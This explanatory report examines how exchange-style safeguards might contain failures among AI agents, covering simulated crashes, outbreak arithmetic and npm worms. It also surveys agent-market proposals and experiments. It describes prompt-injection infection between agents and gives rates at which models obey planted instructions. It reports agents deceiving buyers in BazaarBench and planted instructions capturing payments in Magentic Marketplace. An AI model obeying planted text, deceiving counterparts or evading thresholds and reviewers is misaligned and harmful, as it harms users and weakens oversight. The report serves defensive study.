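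The freeze stops agents' orders for ten minutes once the price has fallen unusually far within a minute. It runs as ordinary software, so it does not have to wait for a model's output. The loss limit stops an agent once it has lost 3% of its position's value. With both in place, none of the runs with a fake headline led to a flash crash.

The comparison with the price bands makes the freeze look better than it should, though. The freeze acts after a fall of three standard deviations, a measure of normal variation. In this very calm market that is only about 0.2%, judging from the size of the random noise. A price band that tight would constantly interrupt trading in real shares. The freeze can be this sensitive because it stops only the agents, while all other buyers carry on. Even so, it stopped 400 Gemini agents about 2.4 times in an hour with no shock.

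The effect of a loss limit depends on what it does when an agent reaches it. Wang and Saxena tested a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares after a 3% loss instead of stopping it from trading. In 400 of 450 runs, the price then fell by more than half. Each round of sales triggered the next, much like the forced sales of October 2025. The order freeze did not help, because these sales bypassed it.

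The main findings held under many changes to the set-up. For example, when a live Luna model made each agent's decisions after the headline, 200 agents crashed the market in nine runs out of ten, the same as with the measured habits. Faster agents did more harm. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall grew from 17.3% to 35.9%.

More reassuringly, when agents worked to different schedules, each deciding every one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs. But 600 such agents still crashed it in 97% of runs. Varied schedules may be the more realistic case, since real agents differ in speed. A market ten times deeper also needed about ten times as many agents to crash.

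### The buyers who bring prices back

The simulated price always recovers because the market's rules make it recover. For every dollar that the price is below $100, value traders buy 80 shares a second. They never run out of money, lose their nerve or doubt that the share is worth $100. A large sale lowers the price only until they are buying as fast as the seller is selling. For the five-minute sale, this gives:

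220,000 shares ÷ 300 seconds = about 733 shares a second

733 ÷ 80 = about $9.17 below the true value

This is almost exactly the 9.2% fall in the simulation. Without value traders, the same sale would have lowered the price by at least $88 (220,000 × $0.0004), and the price would not have recovered. Wang and Saxena halved the value traders rather than removing them, and the fall without agents doubled to 18.4%. The safeguards in the simulation keep agents from adding to a fall, but how far the price falls otherwise, and whether it stops falling, depends on the value traders.

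The simulation also cannot test Brunnermeier's objection that switching off AI traders would remove most offers to buy. Its main buyers are the value traders, which are not agents, so freezing every agent leaves them in the market.

In real markets, buyers like those who ended the 2010 fall in share prices provide a weaker version of this restoring force. The episodes below had very different safeguards.

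| Episode | Halt | Reversal of trades | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, 2010 | Five-second pause | None | Recovered |
| US shares, 2010 | None across the market | More than 20,000 cancelled later | Recovered |
| Treasuries, 2014 | None | None | Recovered |
| Sterling, 2016 | In futures only | No market-wide process | Mostly recovered |
| Cryptocurrency, October 2025 | None across the market | Some compensation | Partly recovered |

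Prices recovered at least partly in all five cases, whatever the operator did. Profit-seeking traders were present every time, so they explain the recovery better than any of the four features does.

But people chose most of these cases because prices recovered. *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) lists a return to roughly the starting price among the key features of a flash event. If a price falls quickly and stays down, people call it a crash or a response to news. Counting recoveries among flash events is therefore weak evidence of how often sudden falls reverse.

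One event on his list breaks the pattern. In January 2015 the Swiss central bank stopped holding down its currency, and the franc rose by as much as 41% in 20 minutes. Part of the rise lasted because the old price had depended on that policy, so collateral had to cover the losses. Some traders who had borrowed to bet against the franc lost more than their collateral. The broker FXCM needed a $300 million rescue loan, and Alpari's British business became insolvent.

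The buying that restores prices also depends partly on the features it seems to outperform, because buyers need a working venue, money and some confidence that their purchases will stand.

Learning programs may not always push prices toward an asset's true value. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein) describes simulated traders that learn by trial and error and can plan ahead. When an asset's true value rose, they pushed the price above it, profited from others who followed the trend, and sold as the price returned to the true value. In a simpler version, they learned to trade less on what they knew, which raised their joint profits and made prices less accurate. These programs were much simpler than language models, and prices did eventually return to the true value. Still, the simulations show that a trader who knows the right price may earn more by delaying the correction.

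#### Leaked data and broken software

Buying an underpriced share makes the pricing error smaller, but no similar process corrects the leak of a medical record. Nobody can buy the record back, because the seller can keep a copy, and each further copy makes the leak harder to contain. People can profit from the leak only by using it, which adds to the harm.

There is more hope for broken software, because its owner wants it to work again and customers may pay for repairs. But repairing one computer doesn't fix the others, as the slow recovery from the CrowdStrike update showed, whereas one large purchase can correct a share price for everyone.

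Occasionally somebody can correct a software failure for many people at once. A few days after the DAO theft, a group of programmers used the same flaw to take most of the remaining ether before thieves could, and later helped to return it. No operator ordered them to act, as was also true of the buyers of 2010, but unlike those buyers the programmers made no profit by returning the money, and they could have kept it.

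Companies can create some of this incentive by paying people who report faults. That works best for faults that someone can still repair.

### How much each feature contributed

The grades below revise the hypotheses stated at the start. They rest on fewer than ten episodes and one set of simulations, so another crash could change several grades. The features also overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate. E-mini futures had a pause, a single venue, detailed account records and margin, and any of these could have helped them recover before many shares did. The last row covers the buyers, for comparison.

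| Feature | Stopping the failure | Limiting its size | Tracing its cause | Undoing its effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central operator | Moderate: the 2010 pause may have helped, but Treasuries turned without one | Moderate: price bands block extreme trades but can miss gradual falls | Moderate: provides one agreed record for its own venue | Strong but narrow: cancelled extreme share trades and left other losses |
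| Audit trail | Weak: good records did not stop the DAO theft | Weak: no clear case of it | Moderate: ruled out some causes in 2014 without finding the main one | Moderate: shows what to reverse, if anyone has the power |
| Narrow action space | Untested: every trading case had it | Moderate: makes limits on price, size and loss possible | Untested | Moderate: a trade has an exact reverse, but reactions to its price do not |
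| Capital requirements | Weak: Knight traded for 45 minutes | Mixed: hard limits help, but forced sales deepen a fall | Weak: no clear case of it | Moderate: collateral pays the other side until it runs out |
| Buyers seeking a profit | Strong for prices | Moderate: depends on their money and confidence | None | Weak: prices recover, but earlier sellers keep their losses |

The central operator's grades fall the most from the original table, where it was graded strong for both stopping a failure and limiting its size. The evidence shows that prices can reverse without halts and that a pause in one market may harm another, though it does not show that halts are useless. The operator keeps its strong grade for undoing trades because no other feature undid them nearly as quickly.

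The audit trail's rating for tracing drops from strong to moderate. Detailed records supported the best research on 2010, but they were not enough to find a cause in 2014, and on public blockchains they often lead to an unnamed account.

The narrow action space is the hardest safeguard to grade and may matter most for AI agents. Every market crash happened with it in place, so comparing crashes can't show how much it contributed. The DAO comes closest to a test. Its attacker could write any program and have it interact with the fund in a sequence that its programmers had not foreseen. Checks on size or price would not have identified the withdrawals as theft, because each was only for the balance that the fund's record still showed.

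## How failures spread among agents and how much a halt must cover

A model provider or cloud host could halt only some AI agents, and the rest could keep spreading the failure. Whether a partial halt works depends on how the failure spreads and how fast it multiplies.

### Six routes between agents

Wang and Saxena list six routes by which one agent can affect others. They also distinguish routes that need compromised agents (ones an attacker has taken over) from routes where agents working as intended can spread harm.

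| Route | Example | Agents that can carry the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Many agents read the same false news report | Any |
| Shared models | Agents built on one model all misread the same kind of invoice | Any |
| Messages | An agent receives planted instructions and sends them to others | Compromised agents |
| Shared environment | One agent's sales lower a price that other agents act on | Any |
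| Shared memory and tools | An agent saves planted instructions in notes that other agents use later | Compromised agents |
| People who pass output on | A lawyer copies an invented court case from an agent's draft into a filing, where other agents find it | Any |

The classification seems too strict about messages. An agent that no one has taken over can still receive a wrong delivery date from another agent and unknowingly pass it on.

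Infection occurs when planted text makes each agent that reads it pass the text on. In one test that Wang and Saxena describe, an email made AI assistants leak data and forward the same instructions to other assistants. In another, a single image placed in one agent's memory eventually affected almost all of a simulated population of up to a million agents. Older computer worms exploited specific software bugs, and fixing the bug protected the machine. But no single fix removes the weakness in agents, because these infections exploit their tendency to follow instructions in what they read, the same tendency that makes agents useful.

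Failures that spread among agents that have not been compromised need a different response. Suppose a faulty agent marks a hotel as closed on a travel site, and 1,000 assistants rebook their owners elsewhere. The nearby hotels fill up, so other assistants start booking early. Isolating the first agent would leave its false notice on the site, and a search for compromised agents would find nothing wrong with the 1,000 assistants, which acted sensibly on what they read. Somebody has to correct the notice or pause the bookings.

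### When one faulty agent starts an outbreak

Wang and Saxena model infection in the way that scientists model the early spread of a disease. Each faulty agent reaches *k* others, and each of those becomes faulty and passes the fault on with probability *p*. The average number of new faulty agents that each one causes is:

R = k × p

If *k* is 10 and *p* is 0.2, R is 2. One faulty agent then leads on average to two more at the first step, four at the second and 1,024 at the tenth.

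The fault can still die out early by luck. The chance that none of the first ten agents passes it on is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. The chance *q* that the spread dies out at any stage is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of this equation:

q = (1 − p + pq)^k

For a fault to die out, each of the *k* paths must either not pass it on, with probability 1 − p, or start a chain that later dies out, with probability pq. With these numbers, *q* is about 0.158, so one faulty agent starts a lasting outbreak about 84% of the time.

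Wang and Saxena take realistic values of *p* from published tests of how often agents follow instructions planted in what they read. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, followed them 10.7% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.6%. With ten readers for each message, the chance of a lasting outbreak would be 14% for Claude and 97% for Gemini. With 20 readers, the chance for Claude would rise to 85%.

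These estimates are probably too high, because an agent can follow a planted instruction without passing it on, and both models have successors. But better models alone may not lower R, which stays the same if *p* falls to a tenth of its old value while each message reaches ten times as many agents.

### How much of the network a halt must reach

Suppose a halt blocks a random share *c* of the paths between agents. Each faulty agent then causes R × (1 − c) new ones on average, and the spread eventually dies out if this is no more than 1. The halt must therefore cover at least:

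c = 1 − 1/R

| R | Smallest share of paths to block |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |

A halt that meets this threshold can still allow a lot of damage if it comes late. Suppose a failure starts with one agent, R is 2, each step takes ten minutes, and a halt blocks 60% of paths. Once the halt starts, each newly faulty agent causes 0.8 new ones on average, those cause 0.64, and so on, for a total of four more. If the halt starts after an hour, about 380 agents become faulty. If it starts after two hours, about 24,600 do.

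The model assumes that every agent reaches the same number of others, that each path succeeds or fails independently, and that no path leads back to an agent that is already faulty. These assumptions are reasonable only early in an outbreak. In a tightly connected group, many of an agent's ten contacts may already have the fault, so R overestimates how fast it spreads.

Unequal connections can make it faster. Suppose half the agents reach 2 others and half reach 18, so the average is still 10. If the well-connected agents also receive nine times as many messages, 90% of paths lead to them. An agent that catches the fault then reaches 16.4 others on average:

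0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 2 = 16.4

With *p* at 0.2, R is about 3.3 instead of 2, and a random halt must cover about 70% of paths instead of half. Halting only the well-connected agents, which make up half of the population, would end the spread almost at once. An operator that knows which agents have the most contacts can therefore contain a failure much more effectively than one that stops agents at random.

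Some agents may be impossible to stop, such as those that run open models on private computers. If R is 4 and a halt cannot block 30% of the paths, each faulty agent still causes 1.2 new ones on average. Agents that nobody can halt may also deal mostly with each other, in which case an outbreak could continue among them even if a halt covered 90% of all paths.

The coverage formula does not apply when thousands of agents read the same false notice, because each agent gets the error directly from the notice rather than from another agent. Stopping half of these agents roughly halves the immediate harm, since the rest still act on the notice. Correcting the notice protects all the agents that have not read it yet.

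A halt on an exchange covers every path through that exchange, so the operator does not need to estimate R. This no longer holds when venues are linked. In 2010, for example, share prices kept falling after futures trading paused.

### Worms in the npm registry

Since September 2025, several self-spreading programs, or worms, have moved through npm, the JavaScript package registry. Broadly, each worm stole credentials from people who installed an infected package, then used them to infect packages those people maintained. The worms are ordinary malware, not AI agents, but they are still a useful test because they spread between automated systems with many owners, and npm's operator, GitHub, can remove packages and cancel login credentials.

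The first worm, Shai-Hulud, altered its first package on 14 September 2025 and had infected at least 187 packages by 16 September, according to Krebs on Security (2025). It tried to infect the 20 most popular packages that each stolen credential could change. Outside security firms tracked the outbreak, while npm and the packages' owners removed infected versions. GitHub took down more than 500 packages in all and blocked uploads that matched the worm, as eSecurity Planet's *Wormable Malware Triggers GitHub’s Push for Stronger npm Security* reports. The US government's alert, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), came nine days after the first infection.

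The spread had slowed within two days, but the worm had already published the stolen passwords and keys on public web pages. Replacing the passwords and keys could not undo any thefts that had already occurred.

#### One missed credential

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source project, in six minutes. Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes, and TanStack then worked with npm to withdraw the packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack's own alerts missed the attack, and that it could have stayed hidden much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the worm also spread through PyPI, the Python package registry, and infected roughly 170 packages across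 npm and PyPI. GitHub could not remove the copies on PyPI because it does not run that registry.

The malware reached the software company Grafana Labs within about a minute of the first release. The company replaced the credentials it believed were exposed but missed one. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an intruder used the missed credential on 14 May to start copying the company's private code. The security team learned of a ransom demand on the morning of 16 May and had suspended all the company's GitHub applications by that evening. The company found no access to customers' production systems and refused to pay, but it could not take back the code or the business contact details that the intruder had copied.

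Grafana Labs had blocked nearly every path, but the remaining one was enough for a serious theft. A halt can push R below 1 and still fail to protect a particular victim. The company began its own freeze on non-critical code changes on 18 May and started to lift it eight days later.

GitHub acted more broadly later in May, when a worm spread through the @antv charting packages. GitHub removed 640 malicious packages and invalidated 61,274 credentials that could publish packages without a second login check, according to Microsoft (2026). Invalidating the credentials was the registry's closest equivalent to a market-wide halt, because it covered a whole class of them, including many that attackers had probably never stolen. Any honest projects that relied on these credentials would have needed new ones.

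#### ChainDrop

Even that did not prevent a larger outbreak in August. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, gives a timeline for 4 August.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:35 | The attacker publishes an infected version of keyv, a package with over 150 million downloads a week |
| 10:17 | Someone raises the first public alarm on a related project's page |
| 10:39 | npm begins to remove infected versions |
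| 13:20 | The count of infected packages reaches 444 |
| 18:10 | At least two packages still offer an infected version as their latest |

The removals began 22 minutes after the alarm, but the worm kept spreading to new packages for more than two and a half hours. Likhith writes for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks and says its scanner flagged the releases within minutes.

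Acting on every such warning immediately would also disrupt legitimate releases. People publish over 30,000 packages on npm each day, and GitHub has a person confirm each detection before it acts. If GitHub removed packages automatically and wrongly flagged 1% of each day's packages, it would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases a day.

The worm could also return after packages were removed. Microsoft reports that it could add files to code projects that restarted it when someone later used certain AI coding tools or editors there. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) warns that cancelling a stolen credential could set off a destructive part of the malware, so victims needed to remove that part first.

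Old worms can also return. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security firm Aikido found a known version of the Shai-Hulud worm in four new package releases after a gap of 111 days. A halt among agents would similarly have to last until someone had removed the planted text from every shared memory, because any agent that read a surviving copy could restart the spread.

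### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. Many of them run on OpenClaw, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as an open-source framework for building agents that use outside tools and services with limited human oversight.

On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. It held 1.5 million access credentials for agents, as well as private messages, some containing keys to other companies' services. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the researchers contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC and that his team closed the last gap a little over three hours later. Another researcher had found the same fault independently.

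For most of that time, an outsider could have edited posts that thousands of agents might read. Each message on such a site also has a very large *k*. If 1,000 agents read each post, R exceeds 1 if more than one in 1,000 readers follows a planted instruction and reposts it.

Wiz describes no misuse by anyone else, so the case shows only that an outbreak was possible. If somebody had planted instructions, Moltbook's team could have deleted the posts, but it could not have removed the instructions from agents' memories or cancelled keys that other companies had issued. OpenClaw's developers might not have been able to stop agents running on their owners' machines either, and each owner would have had to act.

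Reaching the owners of Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents might have been easier than it sounds, because only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI model or a person with a script, so the number of real agents that could have spread a fault is unknown.

### Why spread may be slower

People can lower R before an outbreak starts, although the model makes outbreaks look almost inevitable once R is above 1. After the first npm worm, the security researcher Nicholas Weaver called for a person to approve every release. In May 2026, npm introduced an optional second approval step. In June, GitHub announced that a new version of npm's software would stop packages from automatically running code during installation, which most of these worms relied on.

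Waiting before installing new releases also helps. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, has by default waited three days before suggesting a new release. npm withdrew most of ChainDrop's main packages within hours, so a project that relied on Dependabot for updates would probably have avoided them. The wait doesn't apply to security fixes, and its usefulness depends on somebody examining new releases during those three days, as security firms now do. For agents, the equivalent might be a short delay before they act on a message from an unfamiliar sender, which would be tolerable for a hotel booking but not for an urgent medical request.

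These measures have not ended the attacks. ChainDrop came after most of them, and Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks became ordinary during 2026. But many projects had probably not adopted the newest protections by August, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

Large platforms can also make a halt easier. If one company carried 80% of the paths between agents, it could stop an outbreak alone for any R up to 5. GitHub, acting as a single operator, cancelled 61,274 credentials. But concentration also lets a single infected package reach millions of machines, which gives attackers a reason to target the most popular packages.

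#### Different models, similar errors

Diversity is the other main reason to expect slower spread. Suppose each faulty agent reaches ten others, and a planted instruction works on 30% of agents that use one particular model. If every agent uses that model, R is 3. If agents are split equally between three models and the instruction works on only one of them, R falls to 1 and the outbreak eventually dies out. But if it works half as well on the other two models, R is 2:

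10 × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) ÷ 3 = 2

The benefit therefore depends on whether different models fail in the same way, and there is evidence that they often do. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers, models that erred independently would choose the same one only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In a separate study of a prediction market, ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

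Models that make the same mistakes on test questions will not necessarily fall for the same planted instructions. The gap between 10.7% and 29.6% in the tests of resistance suggests that the choice of model still matters. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, replacing 400 DeepSeek agents with a mix of the three models reduced the fall in the five-minute sale from 17.3% to 12.8%. But the fake headline tends to make all three models sell, and after it 200 mixed agents crashed the market as often as 200 DeepSeek agents did.

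## Proposals to give AI agents an exchange-like structure

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed markets that would give someone the kind of control over AI agents that an exchange operator has over traders. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., September 2025) introduced the idea, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., December 2025) added detailed safeguards.

The December paper argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which has that ability alone. Testing each agent separately could miss this, so the market's rules would have to provide some of the protection. Most of those rules would also help with more ordinary failures.

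### How separate the market would be

*Virtual Agent Economies* sorts sandbox economies by whether somebody designed them and by their permeability, the extent to which events inside and outside can affect each other. An undesigned, fully permeable sandbox is just agents taking part in the ordinary economy, which is roughly where current trends are likely to lead, according to the paper. A fully sealed sandbox would be useless because nobody outside could benefit from it. The proposed sandboxes fall in between, with a limited number of monitored connections to the outside.

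No single company can decide how permeable the market is. If 99 companies restrict their agents to approved internet connections but one gives its agent open access, harmful text can enter through that agent and reach the others. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem and think it makes the undesigned outcome more likely.

Another proposal is for agents to pay each other in a separate currency, with people overseeing its conversion into ordinary money. If prices inside the market collapsed, the operator might stop conversions before the losses reached anyone's bank account. A separate currency would help only with financial harm.

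### One purchase, step by step

A bakery that wants to sell biscuits abroad might have its agent pay a translation company's agent $300 to translate the allergen labels.

Before either agent can trade, the market records its cryptographic key in a central directory and ties the key to the owner's verified legal identity. The bakery's agent then looks for a translator with a good record. The translation agent may have a signed certificate of completed jobs from another marketplace, which is useful if the bakery's agent trusts that marketplace. Share traders rarely need such certificates, because the clearing house completes the trade if the other side cannot pay.

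The agents agree on a contract that states the price, the deadline and the data the translator may read. For a job with serious consequences, the translation agent must deposit a stake, perhaps $1,000. An AI judge compares the finished work with the contract, and a program releases the $300 payment if the work passes. If a separate AI overseer finds that the translation agent acted maliciously or negligently, the stake goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. An exchange doesn't need a judge of quality because a company's ordinary shares are interchangeable.

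An append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, records each step. The finished label then leaves the market through a gate, where a person may have to approve it before it goes to the printer.

If the translation agent developed a fault and began accepting 5,000 jobs an hour instead of 50, the market's circuit breakers could respond in stages. The market might first charge the agent more per transaction or limit its requests, then slow all translation agents, and finally pause all non-essential activity. Other possible triggers include one group of agents taking an unusually large share of computing power, or agents suddenly producing many new tools. Normal activity would resume once the overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Someone would have to define "non-essential" beforehand, and users with urgent work, such as a bakery with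 a shipment waiting, might dispute the definition.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, so they recommend hidden thresholds that change. Exchanges publish their thresholds, which lets traders plan for a halt and challenge a halt that breaks the rules. Hidden thresholds are harder to exploit, but the agents' owners would have to trust the operator much more.

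| Part of the purchase | Exchange feature it recreates | State of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to a legal owner | Access through a known broker | Open registries exist but do not verify legal owners |
| Contract limits that a program can test | The fixed fields of an order | Practical for prices and dates |
| AI judge of quality | None | Untested in a market like this |
| Forfeitable stake | Margin | In use where a program can prove the offence |
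| Append-only ledger | Audit trail | In use on blockchains |
| Gate to the outside | Pre-trade check | In use for single agents, untested for a whole market |
| Staged circuit breakers | Kill switches and trading halts | Tried in small simulations |

The paper itself describes many of its measures as not yet fully developed in practice.

### The leakage problem

If the translation leaves out hazelnuts and the AI judge misses the error, a customer with an allergy may end up in hospital. The market will still have worked as designed, with a complete record of the job and a $1,000 stake.

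Tomašev and colleagues call the underlying conflict the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it affects the outside world, and every connection that lets it do so can also let harm out. Exchanges have this problem too, since a false share price can mislead people who never traded there. But an exchange mostly sends out prices and changes of ownership, whereas an agent market could send out anything from software to a label on a packet of biscuits.

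They suggest starting with narrow, controllable uses and testing several designs. A market only for food labels could have a gate that compares each translation with a fixed list of allergens, which would probably catch the missing hazelnuts. A general market has no such list for most of what passes through it. Narrowing the market makes the gate more reliable but the market less useful.

People could approve whatever a program cannot check, but *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that very capable agents might manipulate these reviewers or send them too many requests to review properly. It therefore proposes that people review only the hardest cases. AI overseers would watch all activity, and other automated systems would place temporary holds on suspicious transactions and collect evidence.

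In a market with a million transactions a day, the overseers might flag 1%, or 10,000. If the automated systems settled 95% of these, 500 would remain for human reviewers. At ten minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work a day, enough for roughly ten people. A market of that size could afford them, but they would see only what the overseers had flagged, and an overseer built on the same model as the translation agent might miss the same word.

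### Registers, tests and payment controls

Other proposals would leave agents where they already work. Chiodo and Müller want a public register of algorithmic systems, listing what each one does, where it operates and who controls it. Only large or risky systems would have to register, which would spare small companies and limit objections about trade secrets. Developers and the companies that use their systems would also need licences, which regulators could revoke after serious harm.

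They support this with some arithmetic. The number of possible pairs among *N* systems is:

N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

Twenty systems form 190 pairs. If regulators make ten of the systems safe, only 45 pairs still consist of two unsafe systems, so making half the systems safe protects about three-quarters of the pairs. This assumes that one safe system is enough to stop a bad interaction, as when one of the two Amazon booksellers switched off its pricing program. Listing a system in a register does not enable it to do this, so the argument is stronger for another of their proposals, automatic shutoffs for systems that suddenly behave unusually.

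#### Admission by tested robustness

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes limiting an agent's economic powers according to how well it holds up under pressure. Three tests, each scored from 0 to 1, measure whether the agent still follows its instructions when they are shortened, rejects invented facts, and changes its position in ethical dilemmas when it should, rather than just its wording.

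The lowest result decides the agent's tier, so a good score on one test cannot make up for a bad score on another. If tier 2 requires 0.5 on every test and tier 3 requires 0.7, an agent with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55 enters tier 2. Each tier has a ceiling on the total penalties the agent could owe under its current contracts. Scores also fade with time:

current score = tested score × e^(−λt)

Here *t* is the time since the test and λ sets how fast the score fades. If λ is 0.1 a month, a score of 0.55 falls just below 0.5 after one month, and the agent drops to tier 1 unless it passes again. Random inspections and a new test after any change to the model make it harder for an agent to pass once and then deteriorate. An agent cannot hand a job to another agent that lacks the tier the job requires.

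Baxi offers a proof that owners would earn more by improving robustness than by improving capability. But the proof assumes that the work in each tier is divided equally among all qualified agents, so a more capable agent never wins extra jobs. Real customers would probably prefer the more capable agent. Baxi also acknowledges that the incentive to improve robustness weakens if most work needs only the lowest tier.

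Another of the paper's claims, that average safety cannot fall as the market grows, seems to be wrong. The average is weighted by the money each agent has at risk. If the only agent has $100 at risk and a robustness of 0.9, the average is 0.9. When an agent with $50 at risk and a robustness of 0.6 joins, the average falls to 0.8:

(100 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.6) ÷ 150 = 0.8

The ceilings are still useful because they limit how much any newcomer can owe. However, they apply only to contract penalties, so they would not cover the customer with the allergy. The design also allows only tasks whose results a program can verify, which excludes open-ended research and most creative work. Nobody has yet tested it in a working market.

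#### Payments and a registry without an operator

Controls can also be added to networks that agents already use, especially payment networks, without anyone having to join a new market. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes separate roles for x402, a standard that lets an agent pay as part of an ordinary web request, and for registries that help the other party decide whether to trust that agent.

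ERC-8004, a registry standard for AI agents, started on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and soon spread to two others. Anyone can register an agent or review one, and no operator decides who may take part. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the registry's first few months and found more than 170,000 registered agents. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of them had a valid registration file and at least one working service.

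The reviews were worse. Faking or destroying a reputation typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents. On each blockchain, most reviewers showed signs of being fake identities under common control. When the researchers removed these reviewers on Base, one of the blockchains, 87% of reviewed agents had no valid reviews left. A third part of the standard, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running.

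*Tempting the Agent* (2026) explains part of the problem by distinguishing protocol identity from economic identity. ERC-8004 gives an agent a permanent number but does not tie that number to the person or company behind the agent. An owner whose agent has a bad reputation can therefore register a new one. This is good evidence for the DeepMind requirement of a verified legal owner, which would make it much harder to escape a bad reputation this way.

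### Experiments with small agent markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised and haggled on Slack for a week without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees met to exchange the goods.

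Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (the median price was $12), but people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model they had. A market that relies on owners' complaints to find bad agents may therefore miss many of them. The experiment provides little evidence about containment, because the traders were colleagues who were trading cheap goods and would meet face to face.

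Microsoft's simulated market, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), looks more like an exchange because every agent had to register with a central server that allowed only five kinds of action. Up to 100 customers' agents ordered meals or building work from 300 businesses' agents. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Some businesses planted false instructions in their descriptions, and with several models, including GPT-4o, those businesses often received all the payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Limiting agents to five actions did not prevent the attack, because the descriptions could contain any text.

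*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a complete record does little without enforcement. Its simulated second-hand market had 100 agents and recorded who owned each item, its condition and every promise to sell it. After 30 simulated days, a test model took control of 20 agents for another week. All five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions.

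When the researchers told these agents to exploit others, the share of sellers' agreed deals that went through even though the seller lacked the item or exaggerated its condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of things the sellers never had. The market held the information needed to block those sales, but the researchers deliberately left out automatic reservations because people on real second-hand sites often arrange sales themselves. An operator that checked ownership before accepting a sale could stop an agent from selling a phone it doesn't have, but would still need an inspection to detect a cracked screen on a phone listed as "like new".

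Safeguards can also do more harm than good. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of five to ten agents under taxes, random audits and circuit breakers that froze agents with harmful records. Strict rules reduced total welfare by more than 40% without improving safety. Charging agents for the harm they were expected to cause lowered welfare from +262 to −67, and the accepted deals were as harmful as before.

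Most of these agents followed fixed scripts, so charges could not change what they did, whereas real owners might repair or withdraw a costly agent. The strict scenario also had a different mix of agents from the one without rules, which may explain some of the loss. The results are better evidence that badly set rules are expensive than that rules of this kind cannot work.

Even the basic trading rules of an exchange may work differently with agents. In a double auction, the format that stock exchanges use, buyers and sellers both post prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language models in these auctions were worse than people at settling on the price where supply meets demand. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) found that simulated firms cut prices more aggressively when they could see more of their competitors' prices, so the price transparency that helps share traders might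 destabilise an agent market.

None of these experiments combined verified owners, stakes, gates and staged halts. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots with a specific purpose, such as managing energy on a university campus or sharing out irrigation water in a farming district.

### Why anyone would join

Traders accept an exchange's rules because other buyers and sellers are already there and because the law requires them to go through brokers. A new agent market would start with neither advantage. The DeepMind researchers think its main attractions might be reliable records and easier dealings with certified agents. Those benefits grow with membership, so the first companies to join would gain the least from them.

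Joining also costs money. If the market adds $3 in fees to a $100 job and prevents every failure, the customer pays $103. Outside the market, the job costs $100 with, say, a 2% chance that the customer loses the whole amount, so the expected cost is $102 and the customer saves $1 on average by staying out. If each failure also does $500 of damage to other people, the expected harm to them is $10 per job, but the customer has no reason to count it.

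Speed makes this worse. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety checks will make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. If customers' agents usually take the first offer, as they did in Microsoft's simulation, a careful business could lose most of its orders by running even a short check. The market could prevent this by holding all offers for a minute and showing them together, much as an exchange collects orders in a reopening auction.

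Governments could make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents, as *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions. This would come closest to the legal role of brokers, but it would be hard to enforce because an email from an unregistered agent can look like one from a person. Insurers could require membership before covering an agent. Payment networks could accept agents' payments only from registered owners. This seems more practical because most businesses want to be paid, although agents that never pay for anything would have no reason to register.

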